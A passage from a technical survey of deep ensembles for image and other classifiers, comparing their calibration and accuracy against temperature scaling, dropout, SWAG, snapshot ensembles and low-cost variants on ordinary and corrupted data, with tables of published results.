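An ensemble of five networks made about 14% fewer errors than a single network, and adding another five removed only 2% more. The Brier scores follow the 1/M law almost exactly. Under this law, going from one network to two should give half of the possible gain. That step lowered the score by 0.023, so the law predicts a score of 0.280 for five networks and 0.276 for ten.

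The results were more mixed for regression, where a network predicts a number and a variance around it. On ten small datasets, ensembles of five had a better average NLL than published dropout results on eight, though often by less than the error bars. Their root mean squared error was higher than dropout's on eight of the ten, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute to training on NLL rather than on squared error. Compared with a single network from the ensemble, the ensembles mostly improved the uncertainty estimates. On the Energy dataset, for example, the NLL fell from 1.61 to 1.38, while the root mean squared error only fell from 2.11 to 2.09.

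They also tested whether disagreement among members is enough to measure uncertainty. On a dataset of songs and their release years, they trained five networks to predict only the year and used the spread of the five predictions as the variance. The resulting 80% intervals contained only 20% of the true values.

None of these comparisons used temperature scaling, so some of the gain in NLL may have been available without any extra networks.

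### Nine methods at their best temperature

Ashukha and colleagues removed this problem by scoring every method at its best temperature. They compared nine methods: deep ensembles, snapshot ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG, test-time augmentation, fast geometric ensembling and cyclical Langevin sampling. Fast geometric ensembling starts from a mostly trained network and saves a copy of the weights every few passes through the data, while the learning rate rises and falls in short cycles. Cyclical Langevin sampling uses long cycles, as snapshot ensembles do, but adds noise to the training steps and saves three copies per cycle.

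The study tested four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and one, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. Its deep ensembles came from 1,024 networks trained on the two CIFAR datasets and 50 trained on ImageNet.

To put the methods on one scale, they introduced the deep ensemble equivalent. This is the smallest number of separately trained networks whose average does at least as well as the method in question. If CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, for which higher is better, the score of method m with k members is

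$$\text{DEE}_m(k)=\min\bigl\{\ell\ge 1:\ \text{CLL}_{\text{deep ensemble}}(\ell)\ge \text{CLL}_m(k)\bigr\}$$

The score can be a fraction because it is interpolated between whole numbers. For example, 100 draws from SWAG scored 4.6 with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which means they did about as well as four or five separately trained networks. The table gives the range over architectures and both CIFAR datasets.

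| Method | CIFAR, 100 members | ImageNet, 50 members |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensembles | 6.2 to 100 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical Langevin sampling | 4.1 to 28.2 | not tested |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 2.9 to 9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 2.0 to 6.0 | not tested |
| Variational inference | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Laplace approximation | up to 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.1 to 1.5 | not tested |

Ashukha and colleagues sort the methods into three groups. Snapshot ensembles and cyclical Langevin sampling came closest to deep ensembles, and they kept improving on the CIFAR datasets as members were added. Fast geometric ensembling and SWAG, which explore the neighbourhood of one solution, performed about as well as a deep ensemble of a handful of networks. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation and dropout, which add noise around one trained network, rarely matched a deep ensemble of more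 than two. The methods ranked in much the same order when the equivalent was based on other scores.

The scale depends on how well the deep ensemble that defines it is trained. On CIFAR-10, WideResNet snapshot ensembles reached a score of 100 with about 70 members, so they beat separate training there. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the separately trained networks needed longer training or a different learning-rate schedule, and that poorly chosen settings hurt snapshot ensembles on ImageNet. They reused the settings from the original papers, so some of the weaker methods might do better with more tuning.

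The score also compares methods by the number of passes per prediction, which favours deep ensembles. On the CIFAR collections, methods that save several copies of a network from one training run typically needed two to five times less training than a deep ensemble of the same quality. But they needed many more members to match it, so each prediction took up to 25 times more computation.

### How much of the lead is temperature

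Before temperature scaling, several Bayesian methods looked clearly better than a single network on CIFAR-10. Much of this lead disappeared once every method had its best temperature. These are the NLLs after scaling, with ten members for every method except the single network:

| Method | ResNet-110 | ResNet-164 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.150 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | not tested | not tested | 0.119 |
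| Variational inference | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.127 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.153 | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| SWAG | 0.139 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.112 | 0.107 | 0.095 |

The likely reason is that averaging over noisy weights makes an overconfident network less confident, and fitting a single temperature does the same with almost no extra computation. VGG-16 was an exception, because its single network still had an NLL of 0.223 after temperature scaling, against 0.184 for variational inference. Variational inference with ten members was also slightly less accurate than the single network on all three architectures, for example with 3.9% error against 3.7% on WideResNet.

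After temperature scaling, deep ensembles still had an NLL about a quarter lower than the single network's on all three architectures. They also made fewer errors, which temperature scaling cannot do. On CIFAR-100, scaling moved them into first place for two architectures.

This is good evidence that separate training improves predictions in ways that rescaling cannot. It is weaker evidence about calibration alone, because the calibrated log-likelihood mostly tracks accuracy. Ashukha and colleagues also tried a variant of the ECE that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin, but the ranking of methods changed with the number of bins. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2021 study by Rahaman and Thiery in which ensembles had a smaller advantage once their members were well calibrated.

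### Averaging over altered images

Test-time augmentation averages predictions over randomly cropped or flipped versions of the image instead of over different sets of weights. It needs only one trained network, and it can be combined with an ensemble without adding forward passes by giving each member a different version of the image.

Averaging a single ResNet-50's predictions over 50 altered copies of each ImageNet image reduced its error from 23.9% to 21.1% and its NLL at the best temperature from 0.938 to 0.805. An ensemble of ten separately trained networks without augmentation had the same NLL and an error of 20.9%. One network can therefore nearly match ten on ordinary photographs, although it needs five times as many passes per prediction.

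With 50 members and augmentation, variational inference and the Laplace approximation had errors of 21.1% and 21.0%, practically the same as the augmented single network's.

Deep ensembles still gained from augmentation when they were large enough. For a 50-member ensemble, augmentation reduced the error from 20.6% to 19.4% and the NLL from 0.788 to 0.739. For a five-member ensemble, it raised the NLL from 0.823 to 0.855, probably because five random crops are too few to average out the damage from extreme ones. On the small CIFAR images, augmentation helped single networks but made some deep ensembles slightly worse. For example, it raised the NLL of a ten-network VGG-16 ensemble on CIFAR-100 from 0.794 to 0.811.

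So a single network without test-time augmentation is a weak baseline for anyone who can run several passes per prediction. Few other comparisons in this literature include a single network with augmentation.

### Accuracy and NLL as the ensemble grows

Ashukha and colleagues trained deep ensembles large enough to show where the gains level off. The NLLs are again computed at the best temperature, and the last column gives results for 100 networks on the CIFAR datasets and 50 on ImageNet.

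| Test data and network | Score | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Error | 5.8% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | Error | 25.4% | 21.6% | 20.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | NLL | 1.087 | 0.840 | 0.794 | 0.723 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Error | 23.9% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 20.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | NLL | 0.938 | 0.823 | 0.805 | 0.788 |

Ensembles of five networks gave 68% to 83% of the largest ensemble's improvement, and ensembles of ten gave 80% to 92%. This supports the common choice of five, at least where each additional network takes a lot of compute.

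In *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020) measured such curves in more detail. They trained VGG and WideResNet networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to about eight times the usual number of parameters. At every width, the NLL followed a power law in M from the first member onwards, provided they applied the temperature to the members before averaging. Six trained networks were enough to predict the NLL of much larger ensembles with a relative error of 1% to 10%.

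The total gain from an unlimited ensemble was larger when Lobacheva and colleagues set the temperature low. A low temperature makes the members overconfident, and averaging then also corrects their overconfidence. The gain was smaller for wide networks, most visibly for WideResNet. The researchers suggest that the widest networks may have needed more regularisation to limit overfitting, or that wide networks may differ less from one another, but they did not determine which explanation is right.

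The ECE need not fall along such a curve, and the best temperature shows more directly how overall confidence changes with M. In these experiments, the best temperature settled at a fixed value as the ensemble grew, above 1 in some settings and below 1 in others. Even an unlimited ensemble can therefore be overconfident or underconfident, so adding members does not replace temperature scaling. The order of averaging and temperature scaling can also matter. Averaging first and then applying a fixed high temperature sometimes made the NLL worse as the ensemble grew.

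### Testing ensembles of ten for calibration

Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, compared single networks, dropout and deep ensembles on six datasets, without temperature scaling. For the four photograph datasets, they used both a small network, MobileNetV2, and a large one, VGG-16. For the two biological sequence datasets, they used a network with one hidden layer. The dropout networks and the deep ensembles had ten members each. The table shows the dropout results for a rate of 0.1.

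| Data and network | Accuracy: single | Dropout | Ensemble | ECE: single | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 78.0% | 77.4% | 83.3% | 1.9% | 6.1% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 84.4% | 84.8% | 87.5% | 8.3% | 8.2% | 0.4% |
| Caltech-101, MobileNetV2 | 94.8% | 93.8% | 96.3% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Caltech-101, VGG-16 | 92.9% | 92.2% | 95.0% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
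| Caltech-256, MobileNetV2 | 78.3% | 78.2% | 83.8% | 6.4% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Caltech-256, VGG-16 | 75.5% | 74.6% | 81.3% | 9.5% | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| PlantCLEF2015, MobileNetV2 | 48.4% | 43.6% | 59.7% | 13.0% | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| PlantCLEF2015, VGG-16 | 40.9% | 41.6% | 54.9% | 13.6% | 10.1% | 10.5% |
| Bacteria | 87.9% | 84.0% | 89.3% | 5.1% | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| Proteins | 80.0% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 7.6% |

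The deep ensemble was more accurate than the single network in all ten cases, by as much as 14 percentage points, but its ECE was lower in only six. It was lower in all five cases where the single network's ECE was above 6%, and in one of the other five. One would expect this if averaging lowers confidence whether or not it was too high to begin with.

Mortier and colleagues also ran a statistical test of whether any weighted average of the members is calibrated. To see how large the ECE can get by chance, they picked random averaging weights, treated the resulting average as the true probabilities, and drew artificial labels from it, repeating this 100 times. They then searched for the weights that give the lowest ECE on the real labels, and rejected calibration if even this ECE was larger than chance would explain. A single network has no averaging weights to choose, so the test checks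 only whether that network is calibrated.

The test rejected nine of the ten single networks but only one of the ten deep ensembles. It rejected dropout in six cases at a dropout rate of 0.1 and in two cases at a rate of 0.6. At the higher rate, however, MobileNetV2 classified only 30% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, despite a low ECE of 2.0%.

Nine of the ten deep ensembles passed the test, but this does not show that they were calibrated as people normally use them. The test looks for the best weights, whereas an ordinary ensemble weights all members equally, and the two can differ greatly. For MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, equal weights gave an ECE of 16.8% and an accuracy of 83.3%. The best weights reduced the ECE to 1.5%, but accuracy fell to 76.4%, below the single network's. The test is also more lenient when the members disagree more, which makes it easier for a deep ensemble to pass. A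 stricter version that checks the probabilities of every class rejected six of the ten deep ensembles.

### Newer and pretrained networks

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the gains from ensembling still hold for networks trained from scratch but are less reliable for pretrained ones. In *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025), single networks reached 89.7% accuracy with an ECE of 3.8% on CIFAR-10, and 73.5% accuracy with an ECE of 5.3% on CIFAR-100. An ensemble that saves training time by adding noise to weights was better calibrated overall than the single networks, and a standard deep ensemble was clearly better still.

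Many users now build image classifiers by fine-tuning a network on their own data after someone else has trained it on a very large dataset. Ensemble members built this way share most of their starting weights. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), they tend to end up in the same low-loss region and differ too little to improve much on a single network. Training several large networks separately from scratch would avoid this, but few users can afford it.

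Ensembles built from one pretrained network can still improve calibration. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) split each of the network's weight matrices into directions and a strength for each direction. They freeze the directions and train separate strengths for each ensemble member, which adds less than 1% to the number of parameters. On image and language tasks, this improved calibration with about the same accuracy, and they report that it performed about as well as an ensemble of separately trained networks.

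Ensembles can add little accuracy when a single network is already close to the best achievable accuracy. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) compared a single network with several kinds of four-member ensembles. On a nearly solved task, the methods hardly differed in accuracy but still differed in calibration. The paper also shows that published baselines need checking. It took most of its baselines from an earlier paper, but reran the single network and the deep ensemble for WideResNet on CIFAR-100 because the earlier values looked anomalous.

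*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in brain scans. Its ensembles combined six different architectures, which should disagree more than six copies of one, but none was significantly more accurate than the best single network. The plain average was right on 95.4% of the test images and the best combination on 95.8%. Each ensemble made the same prediction as the best network on at least 97.8% of the images. All six networks were wrong on the same 52 of about 1,600 images, and the plain average was wrong on about 73 in total. But the plain average had the lowest ECE of all the methods compared, at 1.9%.

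## Benchmarks on corrupted and shifted inputs

The benchmarks above used ordinary test data. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues measured how much accuracy and calibration degrade on shifted inputs, and researchers still use their protocol.

### Ten networks on 80 corrupted test sets

Ovadia and colleagues compared seven methods. The baseline was a single network, tested with and without temperature scaling. Four others applied Monte Carlo dropout or variational inference, either throughout the network or only in its last layer. The seventh was a deep ensemble of ten networks. They used 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet, and scored each method on 80 corrupted versions of each test set. For each prediction, the dropout and variational methods averaged the outputs of 128 passes, compared with ten for the ensemble.

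The table gives the median score over the 80 corrupted test sets.

| Data | Score | Single network | Single network, temperature-scaled | Monte Carlo dropout | Variational inference | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.064 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | NLL | 1.120 | 0.871 | 0.771 | 0.823 | 0.653 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brier | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.363 | 0.299 |
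| ImageNet | ECE | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | not tested | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | NLL | 2.912 | 2.837 | 3.046 | not tested | 2.446 |
| ImageNet | Brier | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | not tested | 0.667 |

On both datasets, the ensemble had the lowest NLL and Brier score and the highest accuracy under shift. Its median ECE was about 70% lower than the single network's. The last-layer methods helped little, and on CIFAR-10 their median ECEs (0.135 and 0.136) were slightly worse than the single network's.

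Temperature scaling, which fits a single number and needs no extra networks, closed part of the gap between a single network and the ensemble on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 it closed 87% of the gap in median ECE but only 53% of the gap in NLL, which also reflects the ensemble's higher accuracy. On ImageNet it closed 43% of the ECE gap and 16% of the NLL gap.

The medians don't show the difference in ECE between mild and severe corruption. The next table gives the lower and upper quartiles of ECE across the corrupted test sets.

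| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.164 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 0.022 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.053 |

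At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling, dropout and variational inference all had a lower ECE than the ensemble. Averaging may have made the ensemble somewhat underconfident on lightly corrupted images. At the upper quartile, the ensemble was clearly the best calibrated method on both datasets.

Dropout also had a slightly better median ECE on CIFAR-10 (0.034 against 0.037) but a worse NLL. On ImageNet, it had a much lower ECE than the single network but a higher NLL and Brier score, so its predictions were better calibrated but less informative.

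In a smaller experiment, Ovadia and colleagues rotated MNIST digits or moved them sideways by increasing amounts. Variational inference was the least accurate method on unaltered digits, but it had the best Brier score by a wide margin on heavily altered ones because it was much less often confident and wrong. This success did not carry over to larger problems. They had to change the architecture and tune the starting values carefully to train variational inference on CIFAR-10 at all, and they did not get it to work on ImageNet. Near-exact sampling of the posterior was also later found to do poorly on corrupted images, so a more Bayesian method is not necessarily more robust.

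### Why temperature scaling fails as the shift grows

A temperature fitted on ordinary data applies unchanged to corrupted inputs. Corruption lowers accuracy, but the logits need not shrink enough to match.

Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and on every ordinary image the logit of its chosen class is 4 higher than that of the other class. Its confidence is then 0.98. If it is right 90% of the time, the temperature that calibrates it is 1.82, which reduces the difference between the logits to 2.2 and the confidence to 0.90. Now suppose that blur reduces the original difference to 3 and the accuracy to 65%. A temperature of 1.82 lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.84, which is still 0.19 above the accuracy. Calibrating the network on blurred images would take a temperature of 4.85, but finding that value requires labelled blurred images.

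An ensemble corrects confidence by a different amount for each input. When corruption leads the members to favour different classes, averaging their predictions spreads the probability over those classes and lowers confidence, which stays high if the members still agree. This gives the ensemble an advantage under severe shift if the members disagree more on the images they get wrong.

Temperature scaling can even do harm if the network is underconfident on ordinary data, because the fitted temperature is then below 1 and raises confidence on all inputs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this with ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, three image networks that get much of their accuracy from extensive pretraining. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, but its ECE was 0.094, mostly because of underconfidence. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to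 0.016.

On corrupted images, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the unscaled networks became less underconfident and their ECE fell. Scaling had already removed that underconfidence, so for EVA it increased the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption intensities and by 0.034 at the fifth. The ECE of the older networks in the same study rose steadily as the corruption increased, as it had for the networks of 2019.

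### Advertising and text

Ovadia and colleagues also used the Criteo dataset, which contains 37 million records of online advertisements. Each record has 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the network predicts whether the user clicked. To create shift, they gave each categorical value a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one, then increased that probability. This roughly imitates categories that appear and disappear over time.

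The ensemble improved the median NLL from the single network's 0.788 to 0.552, but its median ECE was slightly worse, at 0.100 against 0.097. Dropout had a better ECE, 0.085, and an NLL of 0.577, close to the ensemble's. It also had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than about 60% of the categorical values were random. Temperature scaling worsened the single network's ECE to 0.113 and its NLL to 0.829, presumably because the fitted temperature was below 1.

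These results are less impressive when compared with a trivial forecast. About a quarter of the records are clicks, so always predicting a 25% chance of a click gives an NLL of about 0.56. At the median level of shift, the single network did much worse than this constant forecast, and the ensemble did only slightly better than it. Much of the ensemble's gain came from avoiding confident mistakes.

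The ensemble's calibration results depend partly on the measure. It did better than the other methods over most of the range of shift on reliability, the component of the Brier score that measures squared gaps between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. On the ECE, which averages the gaps without squaring them, it ranked in the middle. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the ensemble probably had fewer large gaps but no smaller average gap.

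Ovadia and colleagues ran their text experiment on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from 20 online discussion groups. They trained small recurrent networks on ten of the groups and used messages from the other ten as shifted data. None of the classes the networks knew was correct for those messages, so the experiment could only test whether predictions became less certain, not calibration in the same sense as the other experiments. The ensemble was the only method whose predictions were consistently more spread out on the unfamiliar groups than on the familiar ones. It also had the best accuracy when they mixed familiar messages with unfamiliar text and kept only confident predictions.

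They found the same ranking on DNA sequences from 10 known and 60 unknown kinds of bacteria. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

### How many members, and whether width would do instead

Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 50 members on increasingly blurred images. The Brier score kept improving as members were added, but five members gave most of the gain. This fits the 1/M law, which holds for both clean and blurred inputs. Blur can increase the maximum gain without changing the share of it that five members achieve. Expecting worse inputs is therefore not, in general, a reason to use a larger ensemble, although each added member may improve the score more on those inputs in absolute terms.

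Ten networks also have ten times as many weights as one, which could by itself explain the improvement. To check this, the researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks with twice the usual number of filters in each layer, with and without dropout. At medium and high corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than those of the usual width.

A modest increase in size is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each layer's weights connect its filters to the previous layer's filters. The wide networks still had less than half as many weights as the ensemble. The experiment also does not show whether a single network that matched the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary images would match it on corrupted ones.

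### Better calibrated, but not well calibrated

The 2019 ensembles also lost accuracy and calibration as the shift grew. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 part of the protocol in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, using ensembles of only four 18-layer residual networks and averaging the results over five repetitions. They tested corrupted images only at the highest intensity.

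| Score | Ordinary images, single | Ordinary images, ensemble | Corrupted images, single | Corrupted images, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 95.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| NLL | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.545 | 1.682 |
| ECE | 0.034 | 0.007 | 0.323 | 0.206 |

The advantage persists with newer training code and fewer ensemble members. On the corrupted images, the ensemble's ECE was 36% lower than the single network's, and its NLL was 34% lower. Giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 yields an NLL of 2.30. The ensemble did better than this, but the single network did worse, even though it was right more than half the time.

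But the ensemble was still badly calibrated. Its ECE was 0.206, about 29 times as high as on clean images. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 78%, while its accuracy was 57.5%. Testing it only on clean images would not have revealed this problem, because its calibration on them was almost perfect.

Zamyatin and colleagues also measured how much the members disagreed, by subtracting the members' average uncertainty from the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The difference rose from 0.037 on ordinary images to 0.176 on corrupted ones. Averaging therefore lowered confidence more on corrupted images, but not by enough, probably because networks with the same architecture and training data can make the same mistakes on a corrupted image.

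The gain in accuracy was small. Monte Carlo dropout with four passes correctly classified 57.8% of the corrupted images, about the same as the ensemble, but its ECE was higher, at 0.251.

### Natural shifts and pretrained networks

Researchers can set the intensity of artificial corruption, but real changes in the data may have other effects. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used eight classification tasks with natural shifts, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue samples with different staining and photographs of wild animals from new locations. They trained 420 networks, some from scratch and some by fine-tuning large pretrained ones, and built ensembles by drawing three networks at random from each pool.

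The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their average member, whether or not the members were pretrained and whichever calibration method the researchers used. Fine-tuned networks were already better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of fine-tuned networks were the best overall.

The ensemble members differed in more than their random starting weights. The networks trained from scratch had six different architectures, and the fine-tuned ones started from models with different pretraining data and objectives. *Asymmetric Duos* describes how members fine-tuned from one pretrained network end up too similar, a problem these ensembles avoid. The results are therefore good evidence for combining different pretrained models, but weaker evidence for fine-tuning one of them several times.

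Roschewitz and colleagues also found that calibration depends on whether temperature scaling is applied before or after averaging. Scaling the averaged prediction gave better calibration on ordinary data for five of the eight tasks, while scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift. This is probably because averaging well-calibrated members makes the ensemble somewhat underconfident on ordinary data, which offsets some of the overconfidence under shift. Scaling after averaging removes this underconfidence, so the offset is lost.

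They also found that adding a small number of unrelated texture photographs to the calibration data improved single networks' calibration under shift by lowering their confidence. For ensembles, it often worsened calibration, on shifted data and even more on ordinary data. A similar effect may explain this, with the two corrections together lowering confidence too much.

Few researchers have tested ensembles whose members were each pretrained separately. Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, tested an ensemble of three vision transformers, each pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned. On ordinary ImageNet images, the ensemble had an accuracy of 82.2% and an NLL of 0.65, compared with 80.7% and 0.71 for a single network, but the ECE was about 0.01 for both. The ensemble was also slightly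 better at telling images of known classes from images of unknown ones. Given a random image of each kind, it assigned higher confidence to the known one about 85.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the single network, averaged over several collections of unfamiliar images.

The option that takes the least compute is to leave one pretrained network unchanged and train several small classifiers on top of it. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested this on satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). They added artificial clouds at five intensities and compared a single linear classifier with an average of five, for each of 15 pretrained networks. At the third intensity, average accuracy had fallen from 84% to 34%. The ensembles reduced the ECE for 11 of the 15 networks at that intensity, but the average ECE only fell from about 0.33 to 0.30. At the highest intensity, they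 reduced it for nine networks and increased it for six, and three networks accounted for most of the average improvement.

Temperature scaling did not help either. At the third intensity, it raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

The small effect of averaging is unsurprising because all five classifiers receive the same features from the same network, so clouds that distort those features affect every member. Fitting a linear classifier by minimising NLL is also a convex problem, so different random starts should lead to nearly the same solution. Lehmann and colleagues trained the ensemble's classifiers with a different optimisation method from the single classifier, so some of the differences, good or bad, may come from the method rather than from averaging. Their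 experiment shows that repeating only the last layer can be expected to help little, but it provides almost no evidence about separately trained networks.

There is less evidence about ensembles of the strongest pretrained networks under shift. Hekler and colleagues tested these networks only individually. The networks were already underconfident on ordinary images, so averaging several of them without correction would probably worsen calibration on those images, even if it helped under severe corruption. Gillis and Trappenberg still list how diversity relates to calibration under shift as an open research question in 2026.

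## Separate training compared with cheaper ways to get members

Training five or ten networks separately takes a lot of computation, so many methods try to get all the members from one training run. How well these ensembles work depends on how good each member is and how much the members differ, because averaging helps little when their predictions are strongly correlated.

### Why separately trained networks disagree

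Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks by their predictions and their weights. Their main measure was the share of test images on which two networks predict different classes. They also computed the cosine similarity of the weights, which is 1 when two weight vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. To compare many networks at once, they plotted the networks' predictions using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map.

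Fort and colleagues found that copies of a network saved during one training run often had quite different weights but made similar predictions. On a map of the predictions, each run formed one cluster, separate from those of runs with different random starting weights. The researchers also sampled weights around a finished network, using dropout, random directions and Gaussians fitted to the training path. These samples stayed in that network's cluster.

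Disagreement alone can be misleading, because a bad network disagrees with a good one just by making more errors. Fort and colleagues therefore divided disagreement by the error rate, much like the ratio R that Theisen and colleagues later used, and plotted the result against accuracy. Networks sampled close to the finished network were accurate but nearly always agreed with it, while those sampled further away disagreed more but were less accurate. Separately trained networks disagreed a lot without losing accuracy.

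The usual explanation is that each separate run settles in its own low-loss region, called a basin, while the methods that use less compute explore only one. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Good is a Single Basin?* by building ensembles of five small residual networks that all lie in one basin. For one kind of ensemble, they continued a finished training run at a constant learning rate and saved a copy at regular intervals. For the other, they trained one network for a short time, made five copies and finished training each copy with the data in a different order. Both kinds used as much training as five separate networks. The table gives accuracy. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

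| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single network | 93.0% | 73.4% | 55.4% |
| Five copies from one long run | 94.0% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Five copies with shared early training | 94.2% | 75.9% | 59.8% |
| Five separate networks | 94.4% | 78.2% | 62.9% |

Ensembles whose members shared only their early training kept about 80% of the gain on CIFAR-10, but 50% to 60% on the two harder datasets. Since the amount of training was equal, the smaller gain must come from sharing the early training.

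Good and diverse members do exist within a single basin, but ordinary training does not find them. Lion and colleagues closed much of the remaining gap by training members within one basin to imitate the members of an existing deep ensemble. Distance between weights is also a poor guide to diversity, because renumbering a network's hidden units moves its weights a long way without changing any prediction.

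### How the cheaper methods work

**Monte Carlo dropout** multiplies the output of a layer by a vector z of random zeros and ones:

$$h=\phi(Wx+b)\odot z$$

Here W and b are the layer's weights and biases, φ is its nonlinear function, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Each pass draws a new z.

**SWAG** continues training from a finished network at a constant learning rate and records the weights after every pass through the data. It computes their mean w̄ and each weight's standard deviation σ, and it keeps the last R deviations from the mean as the columns of a matrix D. With z₁ and z₂ as vectors of standard normal random numbers, a new member is

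$$w=\bar w+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\sigma\odot z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(R-1)}}\,Dz_2$$

The term with σ varies each weight independently, and the term with D varies the weights together, in directions they moved during training. But storing D takes as much space as storing R networks. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) used R = 100 for most of its networks, so one SWAG distribution took about five times the storage of a deep ensemble of 20.

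**Snapshot ensembles** save a copy of the network in each learning-rate cycle, which reduces training but not storage or prediction time. Each copy may also get very little training of its own. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) got 16 copies from 30 passes through CIFAR-100, with 15 passes before the first copy and about one for each of the others.

**BatchEnsemble** shares one weight matrix W per layer and gives each member i two vectors, r_i and s_i:

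$$W_i=W\odot(r_i s_i^{\top}),\qquad W_i x=r_i\odot\bigl(W(s_i\odot x)\bigr)$$

The right-hand form lets a computer scale the inputs, multiply by the shared W and scale the outputs for all members in one batch. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, and each member adds only 1,024 numbers.

**LoRA-Ensemble** starts from a pretrained transformer and never changes its weights W₀. Each member adds its own correction to the matrices in the attention layers, which control how the network combines information from different parts of the input:

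$$W_i=W_0+B_iA_i$$

B_i is a tall, thin matrix and A_i is a short, wide one. Their shared dimension, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. This fine-tuning method is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. At rank 8, each member adds 12,288 new numbers for a 768 by 768 matrix, instead of 589,824.

| Method | Training | Storage | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
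| Separate training | M runs | M networks | M passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one run | one network | M passes |
| SWAG | one run plus at least R passes through the data | about R networks | M draws of weights, M passes |
| Snapshot ensemble | one run, sometimes longer | M networks | M passes |
| BatchEnsemble | up to almost M runs | slightly more than one network | M passes, run together |
| LoRA-Ensemble | about M fine-tuning runs | slightly more than one network | M passes, run together |

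BatchEnsemble's training time depends on whether every member sees every image. In experiments by Zamyatin and colleagues, every member did, and training four members took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for four separate networks and 15 for one. Splitting each batch among the members would be faster, but each member would then see only a quarter of the data per pass.

LoRA-Ensemble mainly saves memory. Mühlematter and colleagues found that 16 LoRA members needed about a ninth as much memory for prediction as 16 full networks and took the same time to train. Prediction took 15 milliseconds per image instead of 83, but they ran the LoRA members in parallel and the full networks one after another. On an audio model, memory limits forced them to run the LoRA parts one at a time, and eight LoRA members took 74 milliseconds against 58 for eight full networks.

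### Sampling around each member of a deep ensemble

One could also combine the two approaches by training several networks separately and sampling around each. For small ensembles, this beats either approach alone. Jordahn and colleagues trained each of their models 30 times and formed random ensembles of up to 20 members. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative (SST-2), and molecules whose energy the models had to predict (QM9).

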